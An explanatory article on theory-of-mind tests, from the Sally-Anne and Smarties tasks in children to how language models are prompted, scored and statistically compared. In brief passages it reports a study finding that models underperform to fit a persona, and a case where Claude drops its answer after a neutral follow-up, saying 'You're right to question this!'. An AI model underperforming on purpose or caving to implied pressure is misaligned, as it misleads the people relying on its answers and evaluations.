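# Theory-of-mind tests for language models: trials, scores and what they show

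## What do theory-of-mind tests ask, and what are they meant to measure?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to other people and oneself. Psychologists test for it with short stories, each followed by a question about what a character thinks, wants, feels or is trying to say. They developed the best-known stories for young children. In the past few years, researchers have also given the stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models now answer many of the questions correctly.

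The term "theory of mind" comes from work on apes by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly, and anyone who infers one can use it to predict behaviour. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Theory of Mind*, Sarah watched videos of a trainer failing at something, such as getting out of a locked cage, and then chose between two photographs, such as one of an intact key and one of a broken key. She chose the pictures that fitted the trainer's purpose.

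A simpler explanation is that an animal that has seen keys open locks might pick the key without considering what the trainer wants. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, trace the solution to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed asking the subject to predict a mistake. A character with a false belief acts on that belief rather than on the facts, so a subject who considers only the facts will predict the wrong action. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used this idea to create the first false-belief task for children, a story about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out playing.

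A related term, mentalising, means inferring someone's mental state and using it to explain or predict what they do. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) surveyed a panel of experts for *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, and 66% treated "mentalizing" and "theory of mind" as strict synonyms. The group recommended "mentalizing" for the ability and "theory of mind" for the everyday knowledge about minds that people use in doing so. François Quesque's reason, given in The Transmitter's *The case for redefining ‘theory of mind’*, is that one either has a theory or does not, whereas the tests produce many different scores. Researchers who study language models mostly still call the ability "theory of mind".

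### Sally's marble and the Smarties tube

The best-known false-belief task comes from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) and is acted out with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, so that a child who lost track of the story is not counted as failing to understand what Sally believes.

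All 61 children in the study answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 typically developing children (average age about four and a half) passed both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both trials, pointing each time to where the marble actually was. In the second trial the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, and they pointed there, so a preference for the box can't explain their answers.

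Stories like this, in which an object is moved without a character's knowledge, are called unexpected-transfer tasks. The matching true-belief control differs only in that Sally leaves after watching Anne move the marble, so she will look for it in the box. A subject who always names the old location passes the false-belief story but fails the control.

The other classic test is the unexpected-contents task. An experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube and asks what is inside. The child says Smarties, and the experimenter opens the tube to reveal a pencil. The experimenter then puts the pencil back, closes the tube and asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think it contains. The right answer is Smarties, but younger children tend to say a pencil. In another version, the child has to say what they themselves first thought was inside. Hedger and Fabricius describe a true-belief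 control with a bag of M&M's, in which the experimenter takes the pencil out and refills the bag with sweets before asking, so that the friend's guess will be correct. A subject who goes by the label alone also gets this version right. Detecting that would require a version in which the friend looks inside while the pencil is still there.

Children usually start passing these tasks between the ages of three and five. A meta-analysis of 178 studies, which Hedger and Fabricius cite, estimated that half of children pass at three years and eight months, and about three quarters by their fifth birthday. Some experimenters have reported success in infants, based on where and how long they look, but Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* describes those findings as disputed after large replications found weak and inconsistent effects.

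### The rest of the battery

Older children and adults find the Sally-Anne test too easy, so researchers usually give them a battery, a set of tests that covers several parts of theory of mind.

Second-order belief tasks test whether someone can work out what one person thinks another person believes. Suppose Sally looks through the window and sees Anne move the marble, and Anne does not notice her. The question is where Anne thinks Sally will look. The answer is the basket, although Sally will in fact look in the box. The order of a question is the number of mental states nested in it, and children manage the second order at about six or seven. Higher-order tests nest more mental states. In the Imposing Memory test, for example, a question might be whether one character believes that another wants a third to wish for something. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave this test,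 among others, to language models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The test also includes plain questions about the events of the story, to separate difficulty reasoning about mental states from difficulty remembering the story.

The remaining tests are about what people mean by what they say. In a hinting task, a boy stops at a bakery window and tells his father that breakfast was a long time ago, and the participant has to say what the boy wants. In an irony item, a woman steps out into pouring rain and says "perfect weather for a picnic", and the participant has to recognise that she means the opposite. In faux pas stories, someone says something they should not have said. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, give the example of a person who shows newly bought curtains to a friend and hears that the friend dislikes them. The participant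 must spot the blunder, explain why the friend said it and say what each of the two was thinking. The Strange Stories test covers lies, white lies, double bluffs, misunderstandings and figures of speech. In one story, a girl unwraps a jumper she hates and tells her grandmother it is just what she wanted, and the participant is asked why she said that. Here the participant has to put an explanation into words rather than just point at a box.

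### What a valid test requires

It is easy to assume that a story about minds tests the understanding of minds. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, went through the classic tests and concluded that most of them do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state at all. Their two conditions for a valid test, as de Haan and colleagues summarise them, are these:

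- The mental state in question must differ from the subject's own. (They call this "non-merging".)
- No process simpler than attributing a mental state may be able to account for success.

A true-belief story is designed not to meet the non-merging condition. Sally and the child both know that the marble is in the box, so the child can answer by saying where it is, without considering what Sally believes. Such stories therefore serve as controls and cannot be used as tests by themselves. The false-belief version clearly meets the condition.

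Excluding simpler processes is much harder, and even the Sally-Anne test may not do so. Hedger and Fabricius argue that many four- and five-year-olds pass by using two crude rules: someone who cannot see a thing does not know about it, and someone who does not know gets it wrong. Because there are only two containers, these rules lead the child to say that Sally will look in the empty one, which is the correct answer, without considering what she believes. If a third, irrelevant container is available, children using these rules should sometimes choose it. In studies of more than 150 five- and six-year-olds, many who had passed the standard task did. Such children should also fail stories in which Sally's belief is true, because she cannot see into the box when she comes back and the rules therefore predict that she will get it wrong. Many children between about four and six do fail these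 stories. Using tests that children cannot pass with the two rules, Hedger and Fabricius estimate that only about 35% of five-year-olds understand belief.

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, explain the same failures by the oddness of the question. Sally watched the marble go into the box, so when an adult asks where she will look, a six-year-old may suspect a trick and avoid the obvious answer. In seven experiments with children aged four to seven, they changed the features that might make the question strange. The failures disappeared in a version without words and, under some conditions, when the experimenter announced beforehand that some of the questions were for babies. They persisted when the person asking did not know the answer, and when the character's belief changed during the story. A gap in understanding should not depend on the framing in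 this way, so the evidence leans towards Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür's explanation, although two of the changes it suggested would help made no difference. Either way, a wrong answer to a true-belief control is hard to interpret, even when it comes from a child.

### Doubts about the tests in people

In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) objected to treating the task as the definitive measure of theory of mind. One reason was that passing it also requires other abilities. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she ought to look. Three-year-olds also fail a task with the same structure but no beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. Their failure on the false belief task therefore need not come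 from a difficulty with understanding minds. Older autistic children, however, pass the photograph task and fail the belief task, which suggests that they do have a specific difficulty with belief.

The other reason was that theory of mind involves more than understanding false beliefs. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf are more likely to name it and point to it if their parent was out of the room when it was put there. They are adjusting to what the parent knows, years before they can pass the Sally-Anne test. Bloom and German did not want to abolish the task. They thought researchers could learn much more from a pass than from a failure, and that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be a major finding.

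Toddlers and chimpanzees, though, have little language to rely on, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau show that scores on these tests depend heavily on language. They dispute the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, which they consider unsupported and harmful. In studies they cite, comprehension of spoken language predicts nearly half of the variation in people's false-belief scores, and vocabulary predicts nearly three quarters. For Strange Stories, vocabulary can account for more than three quarters. If verbal skill affects people's scores this much, a high score from a system trained only on text is weaker evidence of a theory of mind than the same score from a chimpanzee would be.

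They also find that well-known results have not been replicated. In the early studies with Strange Stories, autistic participants scored about 1.7 standard deviations below the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). Across more than a dozen direct replications, the gap was only about 0.2, which is not statistically different from zero. Several teams that repeated the 1985 comparison on first-order false belief also found no significant difference between the groups.

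Scores on different theory-of-mind tests hardly correlate with one another, which is the most important result for batteries. Gernsbacher and Yergeau looked at 27 samples of people who had taken both Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people pick an emotion word to match a photograph of a pair of eyes. The average correlation was 0.089, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Even different false-belief tasks sometimes fail to correlate. The correlations may be low partly because several of the samples consist of non-autistic adults, and correlations shrink when most people score near the top. But 0.089 is still very low for two tests that supposedly measure a single ability. An average over a whole battery may well mix several skills, most of them involving verbal fluency.

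### How a language model answers, and how to describe a set of scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given some text, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit a vast body of text, and nobody adds rules about characters such as Sally.

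A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. Suppose that after the Sally-Anne story and the words "Sally will look in the", a model gives "basket" a probability of 0.7 and "box" 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the software draws in those proportions, so about three answers in ten are wrong. At any other temperature *T* above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of "basket" rises to about 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at 2. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token. De Haan and colleagues note that academic studies normally use 0 so that others can repeat the result, and that many reasoning models do not let the user set the temperature.

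Models also differ in how much training they have had, and of what kind. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on examples of requests and suitable replies, often followed by training on human raters' preferences. Developers also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

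A group of models' scores on a test can be described by their middle and their spread. If five models score 4, 17, 18, 19 and 20 out of 20, the mean (the total divided by five) is 15.6, which is lower than four of the five scores. The median, the middle score when they are put in order, is 18, and it would still be 18 if the weakest model had scored 10. The spread can be given as the range (4 to 20) or as the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is about 5.9 for all five models and 1.1 without the weakest. The remaining four may be almost equally able, or the test may be too easy to tell them apart (a ceiling effect), and one cannot tell which from the scores alone.

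## How is a test item given to a language model and scored?

A model can get quite different scores on the same false-belief story, depending on how the researcher asks the question and what counts as a right answer. Researchers usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to two endings of a sentence, have it choose from a list, or let it answer in its own words and grade the text.

### Comparing the probabilities of two endings

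Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, use a story in which David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The text breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model does not have to write anything. The researchers read off the probabilities it assigns to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word, and calculate the log odds:

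LO = log P(start location) − log P(end location)

If "garage" has a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log odds (with natural logarithms) are log 3, or about +1.10. A positive number means the model gives the start location the higher probability, which is correct here because David doesn't know about the move. In the true-belief version, he is present when Marta moves the wine, so a negative number is correct. If the probabilities are 0.05 for "garage" and 0.40 for "fridge", the log odds are log 0.125, or about −2.08. The log odds depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which don't have to add up to 1 because the model also gives some probability to words like "kitchen".

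The study applies this to 41 models and 192 passages, 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions differ in what the character knows, whether he "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it there, and which location the text mentions first and last. If a location's name consists of several tokens, the researchers add up the tokens' log probabilities. This tends to put long names at a disadvantage, since each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. But the disadvantage should be about the same in the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story, so comparing them largely cancels it out.

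That comparison can also show whether a model is sensitive to what David knows, which accuracy can miss. Suppose a model's log odds are +2.0 when David has missed the move and +0.5 when he has seen it. It gets the second story wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as for a model that favours the garage equally in both stories. But only the first model's prediction changes with what David knows. Trott and colleagues therefore test whether the log odds shift with the character's knowledge, and separately count how often the sign is right.

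People can do much the same task. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants read such passages and filled in the missing location. If 80 out of 100 people write "garage" and 20 write "fridge", the human log odds for the passage are log 4, or about +1.39. The human figure isn't quite the same quantity as the model's, because it reflects disagreement between people, while the model's comes from a single system.

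Reading a model's probabilities requires no grader and works with base models that can't follow instructions. The main obstacle is that many commercial models don't expose their probabilities. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, instead estimated them by having ChatGPT-4 complete the same text 1,000 times at a temperature of 1 and counting how often each word appeared. This estimates each probability to within about three percentage points.

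Chat models usually get a question instead of an unfinished sentence, and this change alone can affect the score. A story that stops mid-sentence is closer to the text a base model is trained on than to the fixed templates used in instruction tuning. Trott and colleagues tried both formats on 21 instruction-tuned models. In the question format, they put the story into each model's own template, asked "Where does David think the wine is?" and started the reply with "David thinks the wine is in the", so they could still compare the same two words. Average accuracy was 62% with the question format and 59.4% with plain completion. However, the best models did not improve, and the highest score came from the completion format.

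Models can also do worse when asked for a judgement in words than their probabilities would suggest. Hu and Levy (2023) found this when they tested knowledge of language in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The study used older models and didn't test theory of mind, but it is a good reason not to treat prompting and probability measurement as interchangeable.

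### Choosing from a list

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, show the model a story, a question and two options marked A and B, followed by "Answer:". They then look at the probabilities of the two letters:

score = P(correct letter) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.30 and the other letter 0.10, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The average of these scores is not the percentage of right answers. A model that scores 0.55 on every item looks close to guessing, although it gives the correct letter the higher probability every time.

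The wording of the answer options matters a lot. Many theory-of-mind tests come without wrong options, so Aoshima and Akiyama had to supply them, usually by taking another phrase from the same story or dataset. One control question asks which room a stethoscope was in at the beginning, and the options are "hospital supply closet" and "cardboard box". Only one is a room, so the model can answer without reading the story. In a hinting item, George reaches Angela's office after a long, hot journey, she starts talking business, and he interrupts to complain about the journey. The model has to choose between "george is not interested" and "i want some time to relax first". Picking the hint's meaning from two options is probably easier than working it out unaided, which the original test requires.

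Formats also differ in how often a random guess is right. *TactfulToM* (2025), which tests whether models understand white lies, includes yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and questions that call for a list. Random guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right. If the question is which of four characters know the truth, there are 16 possible lists and a random guess is right about 6% of the time, so a score of 50%, which is no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, would be well above chance.

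Some models don't always answer with one of the listed options. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), in which models choose what to say about things like a poem, used GPT-4o to match each stray reply to an option or mark it as invalid, and analysed only the valid replies. Excluding invalid replies is reasonable when there are few of them. But on a test with right and wrong answers, a model that gives 60 valid replies to 100 items and gets 54 right would score 90% under this rule, and 54% if the 40 invalid replies counted as errors.

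### Grading free text

Strange Stories and the hinting task are scored on the explanation given, so somebody has to judge each answer. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), five experimenters judged the answers from both models and people. Each experimenter coded all the answers to one test and a fifth of the answers to another. They agreed on more than 95% of the answers that two of them had coded, and on at least 88% even for Strange Stories. They settled the disagreements as a group.

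Different teams can mark the same test by different rules, even when the graders within each team agree. For Strange Stories, Strachan and colleagues give 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on how fully the answer explains the character's words and whether it refers to mental states to do so. *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* gives one point per story, and only if the model both says correctly whether the character's statement was true and explains why the character made it. An explanation that refers only to physical events can count as correct. De Haan and colleagues give 2 points for a right answer with right reasoning and 1 for a near miss. If a reasoning model displays its reasoning, they grade that as the explanation. A score of 80% on Strange Stories therefore means little without the marking scheme.

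A program can grade much faster if the test invites short answers. Kosinski avoided questions like "What is in the bag?", because "Popcorn" and "The bag contains popcorn" are both correct and a program would have to recognise each variant. His prompts are unfinished sentences whose next word reveals the model's answer. The software marked the replies that began with an expected word, and people checked the rest. They accepted about 1%, such as "bullets" where the expected word was "ammunition", and marked the others wrong, including some noncommittal ones like "valuable evidence".

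For longer answers, *TactfulToM* finds the closest option by counting shared words, comparing numerical representations of the meaning, or asking another model. Counting shared words is risky because "in the basket" and "not in the basket" have most of their words in common. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) scores replies on two theory-of-mind benchmarks, ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, in two steps. A program first compares each reply with the permitted answers, which settles almost every case. A judge model is then given only the replies that match none of them, along with the correct answer.

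A judge grades much better when it is given the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), even small models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another when the models had a reference answer. Judges without one did worse, and when the judge was a leading model of the time, more than 80% of its errors were wrong answers it accepted, which would inflate scores. The questions in that study came from academic exams. A reference answer helps less when the question is why a girl praised a jumper she hates, because there are many good ways to explain it.

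Checking a judge against human graders on the test in question is therefore worthwhile. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) provides an example, though it is not about theory of mind. Two of its authors graded 235 answers themselves, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement). These values are good by the usual standards, but if graders disagree about one answer in ten, a gap of two or three points between models could easily come from the grading.

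### Settings that change the score

Strachan and colleagues gave each model all the items of a test in one chat, and started a new chat for each of 15 runs. The model's input for each item therefore included the earlier stories and its replies to them. GPT-3.5 made more errors on the early irony items than on the later ones, so it may have picked up what the test was about as it went along. People also see the items one after another, which makes the comparison with them fair, but the answers within a chat are not independent. Kosinski reset the model after every completion, and Strachan and colleagues used a new chat for every item in a later experiment with several versions of the same story.

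The system prompt, a general instruction given before the conversation, varies between and within studies. De Haan and colleagues told models to answer the Sally-Anne and Strange Stories questions accurately "without using many words", but used no system prompt for their own altered stories. Asking for brevity could lower the scores of a model that doesn't reason before it answers, since it has less room to work things out in the reply. A prompt can also describe a persona, and *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports that models underperform to fit one. Some researchers put a few solved examples into the prompt, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists among the factors that seem to affect scores significantly.

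Testing a model at a temperature of 0 doesn't show how close it came to failing. One of Kosinski's controls is about a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. Sam looks inside and then reads the label, so she should tell a friend that she has found popcorn. Over 1,000 completions at a temperature of 1, ChatGPT-4 wrote "popcorn" 88.5% of the time and "chocolate" the rest. It passes at 0, but would fail about one in nine tries at 1. Strachan and colleagues ran LLaMA2 at 0.7 and typed the GPT items into the ChatGPT website, where users can't set the temperature, so conditions differed even between models in the same study.

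Follow-up questions can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In a story by de Haan and colleagues, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Claude, with its reasoning switched off, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it replied "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys, and they gave it 1 point out of 2. The question gave no new information about Jake, but the model evidently treated it as a sign that its answer was wrong, as a person might. Strachan and colleagues left out the follow-up questions that the original hinting task allows, which makes their scores more conservative.

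Scorers also have to decide how to count noncommittal answers. In the faux pas story about the curtains, the last question is whether Lisa knew they were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 often replied that the story did not make this clear. Strachan and colleagues counted everything except "no" as wrong, and GPT-4 scored well below people. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Its low score on the original question therefore came mostly from noncommittal answers. However, the correct answer to the new question is always "didn't know", so a model that attributes ignorance to everyone would also get full marks.

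LLaMA2 sometimes repeated the question instead of answering, and the researchers had it try again. Counting those replies as errors would have lowered its score. Scoring by the probability of each option avoids the problem, since every option has some probability. But this can mean comparing two answers that the model was very unlikely to give.

### All-or-nothing scoring: Kosinski's forty tasks

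Kosinski's study became well known for the claim that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. The models it tested, from 2018 to 2023, are long out of date, but the study is still the clearest example of a very strict scoring rule. It used 40 new tasks, half unexpected-contents and half unexpected-transfer. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories.

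Each task has eight scenarios. In the false-belief scenario of the popcorn task, Sam reads the misleading label and doesn't look inside. Three true-belief controls each remove a cause of her mistake:

- Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label.
- The label is correct.
- A cousin phones and tells Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it.

The other four scenarios are the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each scenario, the model completes one sentence about what the bag contains and another about what Sam believes. It solves the task only if all 16 completions are correct.

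A model that always repeats the label would be right about Sam's belief in four of the eight scenarios, so it would get half marks under ordinary scoring but none under Kosinski's rule. FANToM, which uses conversations that some characters partly miss, similarly requires a model to answer all the questions of one type about a story correctly. Strict scoring doesn't exclude every shortcut, and in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) called for tests of further explanations such as associative learning.

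Kosinski tested 11 models, ten from OpenAI and the open model BLOOM. The small and early models solved no tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 5%, GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. ChatGPT-4 did better on unexpected contents (90%) than on unexpected transfer (60%). *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version in the journal *PNAS*, describes ChatGPT-4's overall score as matching that of six-year-olds. But the children in the earlier studies did not have to pass eight linked scenarios to get credit for a task, as the models did. Many children of about that age fail true-belief controls, so the children would probably have scored lower under Kosinski's rule.

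The effect of the rule is easiest to see if one assumes that a model solves each scenario with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves a whole task with probability *p*⁸:

| Scenarios solved | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 82% | 20% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 96.5% | 75% |
| 99% | 92% |

On this assumption, the 55-point gap between the task scores of ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and ChatGPT-4 corresponds to a gap of about 15 points in their scenario scores, 82% against 96%. An extra point in the scenario score adds about six points to the task score near the top of the range but almost nothing near 50%, so a task score of zero doesn't show whether a model was guessing or doing somewhat better.

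Scenarios that share a story are not independent. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo's task score is compatible with solving anywhere from 20% of scenarios, if it failed all eight in every task it failed, to 90%, if it failed only one in each.

In the March 2023 version of Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. After reviewers' comments, Kosinski revised the stories, which lowered GPT-3-davinci-003's score to 60%, and then added the true-belief controls, which lowered it to 20%. The controls raised the number of scenarios the model had to get right to solve a task from two to eight. If it had been equally good at all of them, and its errors independent, this change alone would have lowered its score from 60% to about 13% (0.6 to the fourth power). The drop to 20% is therefore not enough to show that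 the model had been relying on shortcuts. Finding out whether the controls were harder for the model would require separate scores for each type of scenario.

The margins of error also look too small. Kosinski gives 95% confidence intervals of 11% to 29% for the models that solved 20%, and 66% to 84% for ChatGPT-4. The usual formula gives intervals about that wide for 80 independent tasks, but for 40 tasks it gives roughly 8% to 32% and 62% to 88%.

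## How many trials are run, and how much do they tell us?

Each model in Kosinski's study completed 640 sentences, but the margin of error on its score depends on the number of tasks, which was 40. Trial counts in this field are often less informative than they seem. A researcher can raise the count by writing more items, rerunning the same items or testing more models, and each reduces a different kind of uncertainty.

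The table below shows how seven studies used their trials. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) asked models and people whether statements about short stories were true. The statements contained up to six nested mental states. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three tests from autism research, in English and German. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play repeated games in which predicting the opponent's next move is an advantage. The table includes the 1985 Sally-Anne study for contrast.

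| Experiment | Items | Versions of each item | Runs per model | Models | New human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, 1985 | 1 story | 2 | none | 0 | 61 |
| Kosinski | 40 tasks | 8 scenarios, 2 sentences each | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Trott and colleagues | 12 scenarios | 16 | 1 | 41 | 0 (613 from a 2023 study) |
| Strachan and colleagues, battery | 62 in 5 tests | 1 or 2 | 15 | 5 | 250 |
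| Strachan and colleagues, faux pas variants | 6 stories | 3 | 15 | 5 | 900 |
| Strachan and colleagues, altered false-belief stories | 3 stories | 5 | 15 | 5 | 757 |
| Street and colleagues | 7 stories | 20 statements, 4 conditions each | 1 | 5 | 29,259 |
| Holl-Etten and colleagues | 3 tests | 2 languages | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Sohail and colleagues, inspection game | 1 game of 150 rounds | 1 or 2 prompts | 49 to 100 per prompt | 4 | 67 |
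| Sohail and colleagues, rock-paper-scissors | 3 opponents, 40 rounds each | 1 or 2 prompts | about 566 per prompt, one opponent each | 2 | 184 |

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models on 192 passages each, for a total of 7,872 trials. They compared the results with the answers of 613 people who had each read one passage for an earlier study. Strachan and colleagues report 1,907 human participants, but most of them took part in the two follow-up experiments. The five-test battery had 250 participants, who each took only one test, so the human score on each test comes from about 50 people.

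*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) has a table comparing about forty benchmarks by task format, kind of input and mental states involved. The table doesn't list the number of items, runs or people, so those counts have to come from the individual papers.

### Items, runs and models

More items let a researcher generalise from the stories in a test to other stories of the same kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's benchmark accuracy, which is its performance on a fixed set of questions, from its generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to get into the test. Claims about theory of mind are nearly always about generalized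 accuracy, since the stories in a test are of interest only as examples of their kind.

The choice of items can matter quite a lot. In the correspondence published as Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, Strachan's team reports that 92% of people correctly answered the faux pas story about the curtains, but only 78% correctly answered one about an uncle and an apple pie. One of the journal's reviewers had agreed with ChatGPT's answer to the pie story.

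Running the same stories more times shows how consistently one model answers them, but not how it would do on other stories or how another model would do on these.

Testing more models helps a researcher generalise to models as a class only if the models are reasonably independent of one another. The 41 models come from five families, and models in the same family usually share a training method and much of their data. The sample also often includes both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. It therefore contains fewer than 41 independent subjects, though nobody can say how many. Trott and colleagues don't know what a representative sample of language models would look like, and they limit their claims to the models they tested.

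### A run is not a person

Sohail and colleagues report a sample of 251 people and 2,099 "LLM agents", which are repeated runs of four models. They calculated how many runs they needed the way psychologists calculate how many people to recruit, and arrived at about 36 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference. But running a model again is much more like retesting the same person than recruiting a new one.

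In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Models won more when they were asked to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the prompt had no real effect, was about 10⁻¹⁴⁵ from 299 runs. That is very strong evidence that the prompt helped in these runs. But the runs came from only three models, so they are much weaker evidence that the prompt would help a fourth. It helped all three, which would happen one time in eight even if the prompt were as likely to hurt a model as to help it.

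Strachan and colleagues treat each chat as an independent observation because ChatGPT carries nothing over from one chat to the next. This is fair for conclusions about the particular model they tested. But when they compare 15 chats with 50 people, the scores vary for different reasons. The people differ in ability, while the chats differ only because the software picks tokens at random. GPT-4's scores on Strange Stories hardly varied, which shows that GPT-4 was consistent but doesn't show that language models in general would score alike.

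A reviewer asked why the researchers hadn't given each person, and each chat, only one question. They replied that the standard tests were validated as whole sets of items, and that omitting some could leave parts of the ability untested. They did use a single-question design in the follow-ups, but that design can't show whether someone who passes one item would pass another.

Comparing models with people on each passage also requires a lot of people. If 613 people are spread evenly over 192 passages, each passage gets about three answers. The human log odds for any one passage are therefore very rough, which limits how closely any model could match them. Street and colleagues collected about 52 people's answers to each statement in each condition, then took the majority vote so that people, like the models, had one answer per statement. If each person has a 70% chance of being right, the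 majority of 52 people is right more than 99% of the time. The human benchmark in that study is therefore a crowd's score, which may be well above a typical person's.

### How much repeats add

If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically move if the researcher drew a new set of *n* items. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. The best models in the 41-model study were right on 74.5% of passages. For 192 independent passages, that gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

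When a model answers each item several times, the formula no longer applies to the total number of answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. With *K* runs of each item:

Variance of the score = (variance between items + variance within items / K) / n

Repeats shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer differs from item to item, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance within items 1/6. For a test of 100 items, this works out as follows:

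| Runs of each item | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 15 | 1,500 | 3.1 points |
| No limit | No limit | 2.9 points |

Treating the 1,500 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points, less than half the real one. To bring the real standard error down to 1.3 points, the researcher would have to write more items, for a total of about 570 with 15 runs each or 1,500 with one run each.

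Reading the probabilities directly, as in the 41-model study, eliminates sampling noise in a single pass. If the score is the probability of the right answer, one pass corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

Setting the temperature to 0 also removes sampling noise, but without the same benefit. The model then gives almost the same answer every time, so repeats add almost nothing. In a test with two options, an item that the model would get right 51% of the time counts as fully right, and one that it would get right 49% of the time counts as fully wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between items and raises the standard error for 100 items back to 5 points, however often the researcher repeats them. A temperature of 0 can also shift the score. If the chances of a right answer are spread evenly between one third and one, the average is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at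 temperature 0.

Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. De Haan and colleagues chose a temperature of 0 for a different and reasonable purpose, which was reproducibility. But reproducing an answer exactly doesn't make it a better estimate of what the model does in ordinary use.

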